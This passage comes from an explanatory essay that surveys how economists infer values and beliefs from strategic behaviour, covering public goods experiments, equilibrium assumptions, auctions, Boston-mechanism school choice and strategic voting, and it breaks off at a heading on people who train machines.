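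Strømland and colleagues suggest that one reason people may pass the first test and fail the second is that they think their own contribution influences what others contribute in the same round. Someone who believed this could contribute out of pure self-interest, and an analyst who assumed they knew the rules would wrongly attribute the contribution to kindness. Wang and colleagues consider the second question irrelevant to whether people misunderstand the game.

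In a much larger experiment with 2,042 people, about 40% got a question like the first one wrong, although they too had passed a quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues did not compare their quiz with the shorter instructions used in earlier work. Measured confusion also depends on whether the instructions describe the choice as giving to the pot or taking from it. Wang and colleagues stood by their conclusion in *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*.

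Asking people whether they understood a task is unlikely to reveal whether they did. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024), only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment, only 3% said they didn't know the answer to the question about maximising earnings, but 72% got it wrong.

A better test is to explain the game and see whether behaviour changes. If confusion causes contributions, a clear explanation should reduce them. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies would maximise their own income and the group's. This had no statistically significant effect on contributions, and the researchers concluded that confusion is unlikely to explain the usual pattern. But among participants who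 were paid for answering the control questions correctly, average contributions in the repeated game were 7.3 units with the explanation and 10.1 without it. The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of that size.

The evidence as a whole suggests that both confusion and kindness contribute to cooperation, in proportions that depend on the instructions and how much experience people have. *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2024) also aims to move past the choice between the two explanations.

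### Noise that hides altruism

An analyst who is determined not to mistake error for kindness can end up mistaking kindness for error. Carol gives 40% of the time. That rate fits a selfish person with a precision of 0.68 just as well as it fits an altruist with a precision of 1.35 and an altruism weight of 0.25. If the analyst assumes that Carol is selfish and chooses the precision that fits best, the model will fit perfectly even if she is an altruist, and the analyst will attribute her altruism to error.

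The same thing could happen with the Swiss data. People contributed 41% to computers and 47% in their first round with other people. It is natural to conclude that at most 6 percentage points came from concern for others, and that such concern must be weak. But when people choose imprecisely, even strong motives change their behaviour only a little. Suppose we treat the average contribution as the probability of giving. For the round with computers, where altruism has no role,

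ln(0.41/0.59) = −0.6λ, and therefore λ ≈ 0.61.

For the first round with people,

ln(0.47/0.53) = 0.61(1.2α − 0.6), and therefore α ≈ 0.33.

So a gap of 6 percentage points is consistent with people valuing a unit for someone else at a third of a unit for themselves. This is only an illustration, because people may also have contributed in the first round to encourage others. By the ninth round, contributions to people had fallen to between 19% and 34%, no higher than contributions to computers in that round, so the same calculation would find no altruism. The participants may have become less kind after others let them down, or they may never have been kind and only wanted to get the group to contribute.

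A better way to separate altruism from noise is to change the benefit to others while keeping the giver's cost the same. Suppose Carol's gift brings the others $2.40 instead of $1.20 but still costs her 60 cents. She will still give 40% of the time if she is selfish and careless, but 50% if she is the more careful altruist. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) used a design like this in *Private Costs and Public Benefits* and found that people tended to contribute more when others gained more.

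Many experiments raise the return on contributions for everyone, including the contributor. This makes giving cheaper and more helpful, so a noisy selfish person and an altruist should both give more. But in the 2024 study of one-time decisions, a higher return did not increase contributions. This result is hard for either model to explain, and may mean that some people follow a rule such as giving half, whatever the return.

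### Watching one person in several groups

Another way to separate altruism from private values is to change the company a person keeps. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study games that unfold over time, in which what people do now affects what everyone can do later. In a group g of n people, person i tries to maximise

R_i = r_i + α_i × (1/(n − 1)) Σ r_k,

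where r_i is what i gets out of the situation privately and the sum runs over the other people in the group. A positive α_i means that i wants the others to do well, and a negative one means that i wants them to do badly.

Suppose a chef often passes onions to a colleague, and we infer from how often this happens that passing an onion is worth 3 to the chef. The chef may enjoy passing onions or may want to help. If a is the private enjoyment, α is the weight the chef gives to the colleague's payoff, and the onion is worth 4 to the colleague, we know only that a + 4α = 3. Now we watch the chef work with someone to whom an onion is worth only 1, and find that passing one is worth 1.5 to the chef. Then a + α = 1.5, so α is 0.5 and a is 1.

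This calculation assumes we know what onions are worth to the two colleagues. We usually have to infer that too, and the colleagues may have altruistic or spiteful motives of their own. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that watching each person in two groups can be enough. If there is one more person than a group needs, as few as three groups may be enough, such as the three possible pairs of three chefs.

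The two groups must differ enough in how the others behave. If the others behaved the same way in both groups, the second group would add no information. The effects of a person's actions on what happens next depend partly on the others. For each person, the analyst puts these effects for both groups into one matrix, which must have rank 2S − 1, where S is the number of possible states in the game. When this condition holds for everyone, the analyst can identify each α exactly and each person's private rewards up to a constant.

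Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea with simulated players, using an error scale on which random guessing scores 1. In random games with three players, their best method had an error of 0.024 for altruism when given data from several groups, and 0.352 when given the same total amount of data from only one. A method that assumed QRE did almost as well with one group (0.059) as with several (0.040), but was less reliable in games with four players.

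They also simulated a kitchen in which three chefs worked in pairs. The chefs were slightly spiteful, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0. The error in the inferred altruism weights was 0.008 with data from all three pairs, compared with 0.076 from one pair. For private rewards, the error was 0.016 with three pairs and 0.225 with one. The researchers then replaced one chef with an artificial partner that used the inferred rewards and whose altruism weight could be varied. Making this partner more altruistic helped the remaining chef when the rewards came from the multi-group method. When they came from an older method that had seen only one pair, more altruism didn't help and sometimes did harm, because the partner was promoting things the chef didn't want.

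The theorem makes the strong assumption that everyone plays a QRE with the same known precision. If the colleagues were twice as precise as the analyst thought, the analyst would infer that onions were worth twice as much to them as they really were, and would halve the estimate of the chef's altruism weight. The main method in the experiments relaxes the assumption of exact QRE, but Villin and Dimitrakakis tested it only on simulated players who did follow QRE.

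The players must also know each other's private rewards, which is plausible for colleagues but not for strangers. Their behaviour must depend only on the current state of the game. A chef who helped today to get help tomorrow would violate this assumption unless the state included a record of past favours.

Finally, each person must be equally altruistic towards everyone. If the chef passed more onions to the first colleague only because the two were friends, the method would attribute the difference to how much each colleague wanted onions.

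## Whether the data can tell which assumption is right

Each assumption gives a different answer for x, the value to Ann of meeting Bob at A. The table lists these answers, and its last column shows how often each assumption predicts that Bob will go to A. The calculations with the logit rule use a precision of 1, and the range for correlated equilibrium comes from the record in which Ann's and Bob's choices were correlated.

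| Assumption | Inferred x | Predicted share of Bob's evenings at A |
|---|---|---|
| Each chooses as if alone | 1.41 | 27% |
| Level-1 | 1.81 | 38% |
| Level-2 | 2.72 | 63% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | Any |
| QRE | 4.62 | 50% |
| Correlated equilibrium | 2 to 7 | Any |

All six answers put x above 1, so on all of them Ann would rather meet Bob at A than at B. But they can lead to different decisions when it matters how much she prefers A. Suppose the organisers can keep only one of the concerts and want the larger total value for Ann and Bob, with both people's values measured in dollars. Meeting at B is worth 1 + 3 = 4 in total and meeting at A is worth x + 2, so they should keep A if x is above 2. That means keeping B on the first two answers and A on the rest, except at the bottom of the correlated range, where x is 2 and the concerts tie.

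Ann's own 60% can't settle the matter, because every assumption in the table fits it once x has the value shown.

### Testing the assumptions on Bob

The analyst knows Bob's values, so she can work out what each assumption predicts about him without guessing what he wants. Ann goes to A 60% of the time, which leaves Bob indifferent between the concerts. QRE therefore predicts that he will go to A half the time at any finite precision, while Nash and correlated equilibrium allow him to go there any share of the time. A level-1 Bob goes to A 38% of the time. A level-2 Bob expects a level-1 Ann, who would go to A 70% of the time if x were 2.72, so he goes there 63% of the time. If Bob ignored Ann, he would compare 2 with 3 and go to A 27% of the time.

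Bob actually goes to A 25% of the time. Over 100 weeks, the probability of so few visits would be less than one in a million if his chance of going each week were 50%, and about 1 in 200 if it were 38%. The closest prediction comes from treating Bob as if he were choosing alone, which is the least plausible description of someone who has spent months trying to meet a friend.

That success is partly luck, since nothing supports a precision of exactly 1. The analyst could choose the precision that best fits Bob's choices. The solitary model then fits them exactly at a precision of 1.1 and level-1 at 2.2, and both put x at 1.37. QRE can fit them too if chance has raised Ann's recorded share from 55% to 60%, and it then puts x at about 3.2. No shared precision makes level-2 fit. Bob's choices therefore count heavily against 2.72 and 4.62, but 1.37, 3 and 3.2 all remain plausible, so the organisers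 still don't know which concert to keep.

Nash equilibrium passes this test, but Bob's share could not have counted against it. Passing a test supports an assumption only to the extent that the assumption could have failed. Nash equilibrium could have failed on Ann's share, because it predicts that she goes to A 60% of the time to keep Bob indifferent. She does, but with 100 weeks of data, any observed share from about 50% to 70% would have been close enough. If all shares had been equally likely, hers would have fallen in that range about one time in five. Other assumptions are even harder to reject. QRE with unrestricted errors, for example, can fit any behaviour in a single game.

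The test also says nothing about Ann unless she and Bob choose in the same way.

### Opposite advice from the same data

An equilibrium assumption can fit the data and still be wrong. Kashaev and Salcedo (2019), in *Discerning Solution Concepts*, show how much this can matter with an example in which two firms each decide whether to enter a market. A firm earns η − e if it enters alone and −e if both enter, where e varies across firms and markets. The analyst wants to infer η but doesn't know e, while both firms do.

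A firm with a negative e always enters, and one with e above η never does. If both firms' values of e lie between 0 and η, each wants to enter only if the other stays out, so exactly one enters in a Nash equilibrium without randomisation. But both firms might instead stay out, each for fear that the other will enter.

Suppose the firms are cautious, η is 1, and the values of e are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Then 14.2% of markets have no firm. An analyst who assumed Nash equilibrium would infer that η is about 0.31, and the Nash model would exactly match the shares of markets with no firm, one firm and two firms.

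Suppose a government wants fewer unserved markets and offers firm 1 a subsidy of 0.5 for entering where firm 2 does not. The unserved share rises to 15.8%, although the analyst predicted it would fall to 7.8%. In some markets, firm 2 used to enter because firm 1 was certain to stay out. The subsidy makes firm 1 a possible entrant there, so firm 2 stays out, and firm 1 is too cautious to take its place.

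Kashaev and Salcedo also prove that, with the right kind of data, an analyst can tell which assumption is correct. The analyst needs a variable that affects behaviour only through one firm's profit, such as the distance from a market to that firm's existing network. It must vary enough that the firm is almost certain to enter some markets and almost certain to avoid others. Where a firm's rival is almost certain to stay out, the firm has little reason to worry about the rival, so the analyst can infer the firm's profits from its choices without assuming anything about beliefs. The analyst can then use the remaining markets to see what firms do when either might enter.

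The main theorem assumes that behaviour is rationalizable, meaning that each firm's choice is a best response to some belief that allows for the other's rationality. It can distinguish Nash equilibrium from other rationalizable behaviour, and an extension covers collusion and one form of extreme caution, but not firms that make mistakes. The theorem also requires that behaviour respond only to profit. Without that condition, data generally can't show whether Bob is playing a Nash equilibrium or behaving in some other rationalizable way, even if the analyst knows his values and everyone else's payoffs.

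### Why simplicity does not separate values from irrationality

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this doesn't work for values. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents the person's values, and a planner, which turns values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and has to work out the planner and the values. The argument has six steps:

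1. Any values fit the behaviour if combined with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores values and always produces that behaviour.
2. The observer might therefore look for the simplest combination, meaning the one with the shortest computer program.
3. No combination can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because running the planner on the values produces the behaviour.
4. Some absurd combinations are hardly more complicated than the behaviour, so they are among the simplest.
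5. Reversing both the values and what the planner aims for leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no complexity.
6. The combination that people would consider reasonable is probably more complicated, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail.

If all six steps hold, a preference for simplicity favours absurd explanations over the reasonable one and doesn't distinguish the reasonable one from its opposite.

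In Ann's case, one absurd explanation is that she values nothing and goes to concerts out of habit. Another is that she values only doing exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. A third is that she hates doing exactly what she does and always makes the worst choice. Step 5 is easy to see in the logit rule, which depends only on precision multiplied by value. Ann would have the same 60% if her precision were −1 and meeting Bob were worth −x at A and −1 at B. She would then dislike meeting Bob and more often choose the concert with the lower expected value to her.

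Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is about a single person's planner and values. In a game, the analyst also has to infer beliefs about the other players, which makes the problem harder.

One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this but reply that any sensible language can express operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum in a few symbols. This is true of ordinary languages, but there is no agreed definition of a sensible one.

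Step 6 is more doubtful, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They point out that biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and may change their minds. But if Ann's values and biases produced her behaviour, the shortest program for her behaviour might already contain something much like them. The reasonable explanation would then be nearly as simple as the absurd ones. Even so, by step 5, the opposite of the reasonable explanation would be about as simple.

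Armstrong and Mindermann don't see the result as a reason for despair. They hope that a few assumptions about the planner and the values will let an observer infer the rest from enough data. They call such assumptions normative because these concern what counts as approximately rational and cannot come from observation alone. The assumption that Ann tends to choose better options over worse ones rules out the version of her that dislikes Bob, and it is already part of every assumption in the table. The result therefore doesn't prevent an analyst from comparing the assumptions in the table with each other, but doing so requires situations in which they make different predictions.

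### Creating situations in which the assumptions disagree

The simplest way to remove doubt about Ann's beliefs is to control them. Suppose Bob lets a random draw decide where he goes, and Ann knows the odds. The assumptions predict that she will go to A this often:

| Assumption and inferred x | If Bob goes to A with probability 25% | If Bob goes to A with probability 50% |
|---|---|---|
| As if alone, 1.41 | 60% | 60% |
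| Level-1, 1.81 | 43% | 60% |
| Level-2, 2.72 | 48% | 70% |
| Nash equilibrium, 3 | Any | 100% |
| QRE, 4.62 | 60% | 86% |

The two draws together distinguish all five. If Ann responds to the odds and follows the logit rule, the analyst can work out x and her precision from her choices without assuming anything about how she forms beliefs. The analyst can then use the original record to infer what she expected Bob to do. This assumes that Ann believes the stated odds and cares as much about meeting Bob when a draw sent him as when he chose to come.

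Paying Ann 50 cents whenever she goes to A measures her precision but can't show what she believes. If Bob's behaviour stays the same, the solitary, level-k and QRE models all predict the same rise in her share of visits to A, from 60% to 71%. The payment separates these models from Nash equilibrium, which predicts that Ann will stay at 60% and Bob will cut his visits to A from 25% to 12.5%.

Outside the laboratory, a tax or toll can serve the same purpose as a payment. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* studies this case, in which the analyst knows how much each change adds to the payoffs but not the original payoffs.

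Changing the number of players can also expose a wrong assumption. The Houston students bid for the same objects against two rivals and against five. An analyst who assumed Nash equilibrium and risk-neutral bidders would infer values about 16% higher from the bids against two rivals than from the bids against five, and would know that something was wrong without seeing the true values. The discrepancy would not show whether the students disliked risk or misjudged their rivals. The check also requires values that don't change with the number of bidders, but in a real auction more people may turn up because the object is worth more.

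The analyst could also simply ask Ann how likely Bob is to be at A. An answer of 25% would suggest that her beliefs are correct, 38% would fit level-2 and 50% would fit level-1. Her answer q can also replace the assumption about beliefs altogether. At a precision of 1,

x = (0.41 + 1 − q)/q.

The value of x is sensitive to small errors in her answer. If she says 20%, x is about 6.0, but if she says 30%, it is about 3.7. People also don't always act on the beliefs they report, as Goeree and García-Pola found.

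If researchers assign people's values in an experiment, they can learn how those people choose, and an analyst can apply the result to similar people whose values are unknown. The analyst then has to assume that both groups choose with the same precision, even if one has had more practice or has more at stake.

Sometimes the analyst can avoid the problem by testing a policy directly. The government in the entry example could offer its subsidy in some randomly chosen markets and count how many remain unserved. As *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* points out, such trials don't depend on a model of behaviour, but testing many policies leaves few observations for each. Inferring values lets the analyst compare many more policies, if the model is right.

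### Choosing what to observe next

An analyst who takes part in the game can choose each new situation based on what earlier ones showed. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it. For example, a ranger decides how often to patrol each area, and a poacher decides where to hunt. The follower obeys the logit rule with a precision the leader knows. The leader tries to learn enough about the follower's values to choose a good strategy.

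Bergerault and colleagues prove that watching the follower respond to a single strategy may not be enough, however long the leader watches. Suppose the leader goes left half the time and right half the time, and wants the follower to choose up instead of down. The follower chooses up and down equally often. One kind of follower likes up more when the leader goes left more often, and another kind likes it less. Both are indifferent when the leader goes left half the time, so they behave identically. If the leader always went left and the follower's precision were 1, the first kind would choose up 62% of the time and the second 38%. The leader has to try another strategy to learn whether to go left more or less often.

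The proposed method first tries a planned variety of strategies, then repeatedly estimates the follower's values and picks the strategy whose response should be most informative. The leader's loss from relying on estimated values shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving the loss takes about four times as many observations. Bergerault and colleagues proved that no method can substantially improve on this rate in the worst case. The leader doesn't have to learn the follower's exact values, because some differences between possible values don't affect which strategy is best.

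In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method did about as well as the alternatives or better, even though some of them had the advantage of learning from players already in equilibrium. However, its theoretical guarantee requires a starting phase whose length grows exponentially with the follower's precision and the possible size of the rewards.

Active probing learns values efficiently once the analyst has chosen a behavioural assumption. It wasn't designed to test that assumption, and the simulated poachers followed the logit rule that the method assumed. If real poachers were less precise than the ranger assumed, the ranger would underestimate how much they cared about the differences between areas. Still, data from varied ranger strategies can reveal a bad assumption, because one set of values has to explain the poachers' responses to all of them.

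### Accepting a range

An analyst who can't justify a particular assumption can assume less and report every value that remains possible. The survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes work by Aradillas-López and Tamer (2008) that compares what an analyst can learn by assuming Nash equilibrium with what they can learn by assuming only "level-k rationality". Level-k rationality is a much weaker assumption than the level-k model, despite the similar name. It requires only that players best respond to some belief, that they expect the others to do the same, and so on for k steps, without requiring anyone's reasoning to start from a random level-0 player.

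For Ann, this is too weak to be useful, because every positive x fits her record if we allow her any belief about Bob. Adding more steps of reasoning doesn't help, because both of Bob's choices are reasonable too.

The data are more informative in the entry game. If 14.2% of markets have no firm and 25% have two, assuming Nash equilibrium without randomisation gives an η of 0.31. Assuming only that the firms' behaviour is rationalizable allows any η from 0.31 to 0.41, or from 1 upwards. These values include the true η of 1, which the Nash estimate excludes. An analyst who reported them all would not have promised the government that the subsidy would work.

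Such sets can be very large. *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* (2016) describes one, for a class of two-action games, as "unbounded and quite large". Sometimes the size is partly due to the method. The survey explains that in games with more than two players or actions, a common technique can return an outer region, a set that may include values the assumption rules out.

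Other methods keep the assumption that players best respond and have correct beliefs, but don't specify what information they have. One bidder for an oil lease may have a geological survey that another lacks, and the analyst rarely knows who knew what. Bayes correlated equilibrium deals with this by extending correlated equilibrium to games in which players are uncertain about the payoffs. It is a joint distribution ψ over the state of the world θ, the players' known signals t and their actions a, such that

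Σ ψ(θ, t, a) [u_i(a; θ) − u_i(a_i′, a_−i; θ)] ≥ 0

for every player i, signal t_i, action a_i and alternative a_i′. The sum runs over the state and the other players' signals and actions. In words, nobody gains by switching to another action, given their signal and what their own action tells them. The distribution must also match the assumed probabilities of the states and signals.

Bergemann and Morris proved that Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that can arise in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium when players may have any additional information. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Tamer, Ziani and Syrgkanis, 2017) uses this theorem to infer values from bids. For any proposed distribution of values, a linear program can check whether the observed bids could have resulted from some information the bidders had. The method allows bidders to have different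 information in different auctions. It can also calculate the highest and lowest revenue a new auction design might produce.

Suppose two bidders compete for objects that are worth the same to both, no object is worth more than $100, and the average winning bid is $25. Bidders in equilibrium don't lose money on average, so the mean value of the objects is at least $25. A formula in the paper gives an upper limit of $75, using only the revenue and some of the equilibrium conditions. The full distribution of bids can narrow this range considerably.

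In simulations where the analyst knew the shape of the value distribution, the ranges would have been quite narrow with unlimited data. For one parameter with a true value of 4, the range would have been 4.0 to 4.5. The estimated range was 1.5 to 6.5 with 100 auctions and 3.0 to 5.5 with 500. For this parameter, having too few auctions widened the range more than not knowing the bidders' information did.

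The ranges were wider with real data. Tamer and colleagues analysed 584 auctions of offshore oil leases with two bidders each, where the average bid was about $990 per acre, and found that the mean value of a lease could be anywhere from zero to about $4,000 per acre. They consider this range fairly small because their model allowed values of up to $40,000. It would be narrow enough to reject a claim that the leases were worth $10,000 per acre on average, but too wide to choose between a minimum price of $500 and one of $2,000.

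Sometimes analysts can do without knowing the bidders' information at no cost. If each bidder has an independent private value and can bid any amount in a first-price auction, every bid still implies exactly one value:

v = b + G(b | b)/g(b | b).

Here G(b | b) is the probability that the highest rival bid is below b in auctions where this bidder bid b, and g(b | b) is its density. The rivals' bids in those auctions reflect whatever the bidder knew about them. Suppose someone who bids $40 wins half the time, and a slightly higher bid would raise the chance of winning by one percentage point per dollar. The bidder's value is then 40 + 0.5/0.01 = $90. Bidders can raise or lower their bids by any small amount, so the best bid determines the value exactly. Ann has only two options, so her correlated record gives a range.

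Entry games also have few options. Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2020), in *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*, let firms have any information about their rivals, as long as each firm knows its own payoffs, and found that the ranges are informative in simple games. In their study of how large malls affect local supermarkets in Italy, the estimates and predictions differed from those under stricter assumptions. *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures* also obtained useful bounds for local grocery markets, and found that stricter assumptions about information could give qualitatively misleading predictions.

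How narrow a range has to be depends on the decision. Ann's range of 2 to 7 is wide, but it is enough for the organisers, because A is at least as good as B for every x in it. If they think she might be reasoning only one step ahead, they also have to consider x = 1.37, which favours B. They could then ask Ann what she expects of Bob, or have him toss a coin for a few weeks and watch what she does.

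## When people adapt their choices to whoever uses the data

Ann would go to the same concerts whether or not an analyst kept a record of them. But parents who rank schools know that the school district will use their ranking to decide where their child goes. Voters and people who give feedback to a machine-learning system also know that someone will act on their answers. All of these people have a reason to tailor their answers to whoever uses the data, and an analyst who takes those answers at face value may mistake a strategic answer for what the person values.

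### Ranking schools under the Boston mechanism

Many cities ask families to rank schools and then allocate places by computer. Under the Boston mechanism, also known as immediate acceptance, each school first considers only the students who ranked it first. It admits them permanently until it is full, choosing by priority (for siblings of current students, for example) and then by lottery. Rejected students can get into their second choice only if it still has places. Popular schools often fill up in the first round, leaving no places for students who ranked them second.

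Suppose school A is worth 10 to a family, school B is worth 6 and the fallback is worth 0. The child has a 20% chance of getting into A if the family ranks it first. The child is certain to get into B if the family ranks it first, but otherwise B will be full. Ranking A first is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, while ranking B first is worth 6. The family therefore ranks B first, and someone who read the form literally would conclude that it prefers B.

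An analyst who assumes that the family maximises expected value and knows its chances would conclude only that A is worth at most five times as much as B, and could be worth less than B. If the family had ranked A first, the same analyst would have inferred that A was worth at least five times as much as B, a much stronger conclusion than the literal reading would give.

But that conclusion could easily be wrong. If the family mistakenly thought its chance at A was 70%, it would expect ranking A first to be worth 7, so it would rank A first. The analyst, knowing that B is worth 6, would then infer that A is worth at least 30, when it is really worth 10.

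The main alternative is deferred acceptance, in which schools admit students only provisionally. A school will drop a student if a later applicant has a higher priority or a better lottery number, no matter where that applicant ranked the school. Ranking A first therefore doesn't hurt a child's chances at B. If the form has room for every school, an honest ranking is the best one whatever the family believes about its chances. Mechanisms with this property are called strategyproof.

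One advantage of the Boston mechanism is that it lets families show how strongly they prefer a school. Suppose a second family also values A at 10 but values B at only 1. It will rank A first, because a 20% chance at A is worth 2, more than B's 1. The Boston mechanism thus steers places at A towards families for whom B is a poor substitute. Under deferred acceptance, both families would rank A first and have the same chance in the lottery. Whether this advantage outweighs the harm from families' mistakes depends on how much they value the schools, which economists have to infer from the rankings.

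### Different assumptions, opposite verdicts

Agarwal and Somaini (2018), in *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports*, studied kindergarten admissions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where about 400 children a year competed for places under the Boston mechanism. Families could rank up to three schools, and children had priority at the two schools closest to home. Just beyond the distance at which a child lost priority at a school, the probability that the family ranked it first dropped by about 6 percentage points, or about 7 points at the most competitive schools. Tastes are unlikely to change so abruptly with distance, so some families were probably responding to the rules.

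To infer what the schools were worth to families, Agarwal and Somaini treated each list a family could submit as a lottery ticket that gives a child some chance at each school. They estimated these chances by repeatedly simulating admissions with random samples of the submitted lists. They then looked for school values that gave each family's submitted list a higher expected value than any other list. Like the auction formula, this method uses the other players' observed behaviour in place of a family's beliefs about them.

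Estimates for one school, Graham & Parks, show how much the assumption matters. The school was so popular that families who paid full price for school lunches had no chance of a place unless they had priority. If we take these families' lists at face value, we infer that they would have travelled 1.29 miles further to go there than to an average school. If we assume equilibrium, the figure rises to 1.93 miles, because we account for some families wanting the school but not listing it.

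For families who qualified for free or cheaper lunches, the correction instead lowers the school's estimated value, from 0.40 miles above the average school to 0.20 miles below. The school held places for their children and rarely turned them away, so these families had no strategic reason to avoid listing it. Few of them listed it, so they probably didn't like it much.

District officials sometimes cite the share of children who get their first choice as a sign of satisfaction. In Cambridge, 83% of children got into the school their family had listed first, but under the equilibrium assumption only 72% got into the family's true favourite.

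Agarwal and Somaini also estimated a model in which some families list schools honestly even when it hurts them, while the rest are strategic and have correct beliefs. They estimated that about a third of families were honest. These families got their true favourite slightly more often than strategic families (78% against 76%), because they always ranked it first, but they got their second choice only half as often. The model had to assume that the two groups had the same tastes, because almost any list is the best one for some set of values. A list alone therefore can't show whether a family was naive or had values that made honesty its best strategy.

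Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell (2020), in *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices*, likewise estimated preferences and sophistication together, using data from Barcelona. They found that switching from the Boston mechanism to deferred acceptance would reduce average welfare by €1,020 and create more losers than winners. Agarwal and Somaini report that an earlier version of the study put the share of strategic households above 94%. They suggest that the share may be higher than in Cambridge because more families in Barcelona got the school they listed first.

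None of these estimates used direct evidence about what families believed. For *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2020) interviewed 417 households in New Haven, Connecticut. The city used the Boston mechanism or a close variant of it for its high schools. Parents were asked which schools they liked best and what chance of admission they thought a child would have under various hypothetical lists. Their answers about admission chances were off by an average of 37 percentage points. In particular, parents underestimated how much ranking a school lower reduces a child's chance of admission.

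Of the parents who had applied, 32% put a school other than their favourite first. About half of these made a clear mistake, because the school they put first was harder to get into than their favourite. Whether families listed their favourite first depended on their beliefs about their chances of admission. Once the researchers accounted for those beliefs, the true chances made no difference.

Kapor and colleagues then estimated the welfare effects of deferred acceptance twice, once using the survey and once assuming families had correct beliefs. The table compares their results with those from the other two cities. A positive number means families would gain on average. Where the gain is given as a distance, it is the reduction in travel per trip that families would value equally.

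| City | Assumption about families | Average gain from switching to deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | List schools honestly | 0.07 miles |
| Cambridge | Strategic, with correct beliefs | −0.08 miles |
| Cambridge | Strategic, with beliefs based on last year | −0.03 miles |
| Cambridge | Some honest, some strategic | −0.07 miles |
| Barcelona | Differ in sophistication | −€1,020 |
| New Haven | Strategic, with correct beliefs | −1.8 miles |
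| New Haven | Strategic, with beliefs as surveyed | 3.9 miles |

The differences in Cambridge are too small to matter much, since 0.08 miles is about 130 metres. In New Haven, assuming correct beliefs reverses a large effect. The assumption rules out mistakes about admissions chances, so the calculation omits the Boston mechanism's main drawback. For example, the analyst thinks A is worth at least 30 to the family that overestimated its chance there, and so values its 20% chance at 6 or more. In fact the chance is worth 2, and the family gave up a certain 6 to get it.

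The New Haven survey was conducted after families learned their children's placements, so some parents may have misremembered what they had believed. Only 72% correctly recalled which school they had listed first, but leaving out the parents who didn't made no difference to the conclusions. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Kapor and colleagues ignored families' later decisions about whether to accept a place, the estimated loss under correct beliefs shrank from 1.8 miles to 0.2.

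Changing the mechanism also helps little unless families change their behaviour. With room for four schools on the form, switching to deferred acceptance produced an estimated gain of 3.5 miles if everyone ranked schools honestly, but 0.4 miles if everyone submitted the same lists as before. Giving every family accurate beliefs about their chances of admission under the existing mechanism would have produced a gain of 4.5 miles, slightly more than switching. However, families who had used the district's information about admissions were no better at judging their chances.

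Even honest lists partly reflect families' beliefs about their admissions chances. Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues show in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* that these beliefs affect how families search for schools, including under strategyproof mechanisms. A family that never looked into a school because it seemed out of reach may leave it off an honest list, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the family didn't want it.

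### Votes for a second choice

Voters face a similar problem when there are three or more candidates. Suppose a voter values a win by the Left candidate at 10, the Centre candidate at 6 and the Right candidate at 0. Her vote matters only if it makes or breaks a tie, which changes a candidate's chance of winning by one half. In the model of Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, a strategic voter therefore votes for the candidate k with the highest value of

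½ Σ T_kl (u_k − u_l),

where u_k is what a win by k is worth to her, T_kl is how likely she thinks a close finish between k and l is, and the sum runs over the other candidates.

Suppose she thinks that if her vote matters, there is an 85% chance it will decide between Centre and Right, a 10% chance between Left and Right, and a 5% chance between Left and Centre. Voting for Left is then worth ½(0.10 × 10 + 0.05 × 4) = 0.6, and voting for Centre is worth ½(0.85 × 6 − 0.05 × 4) = 2.45, so she votes for Centre even though Left is her favourite.

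Her vote reveals something about her values. Right is her least favourite candidate, so no term in the sum for Right can be positive, and she has no reason to vote for Right whatever she believes about the race. An analyst who doesn't know her beliefs can therefore infer from her vote for Centre that Centre is not her last choice, but can't tell whether it is her first.

Kawai and Watanabe estimated how common strategic voters are by comparing towns within and across electoral districts in Japan. If everyone voted for their favourite, two equally liberal towns should vote alike, even if one is in a liberal district and the other in a conservative one. But strategic voters in the conservative district may give up on the liberal candidate and vote for the centrist. The method assumes that everyone in a district has the same beliefs about which candidates might tie, but it doesn't require those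 beliefs to be fully consistent with the election result.

Kawai and Watanabe estimated that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% voted for someone other than their favourite. The numbers differ because a strategic voter's best choice is usually her favourite. Earlier researchers had compared votes with stated preferences, which measures only how many people vote for someone other than their favourite. That number can change with the electoral rules or the candidates' prospects, even if people's values and sophistication stay the same.

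An analyst who assumed that everyone voted for their favourite would thus be right about the vast majority of people, but the rest can still decide elections. In their 2010 draft, which estimated somewhat more votes for someone other than the voter's favourite, Kawai and Watanabe calculated that if everyone had voted for their favourite, one party would have won 17 to 40 more of the 175 seats in their data, and another would have won 20 to 45 fewer.

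### People who teach a machine

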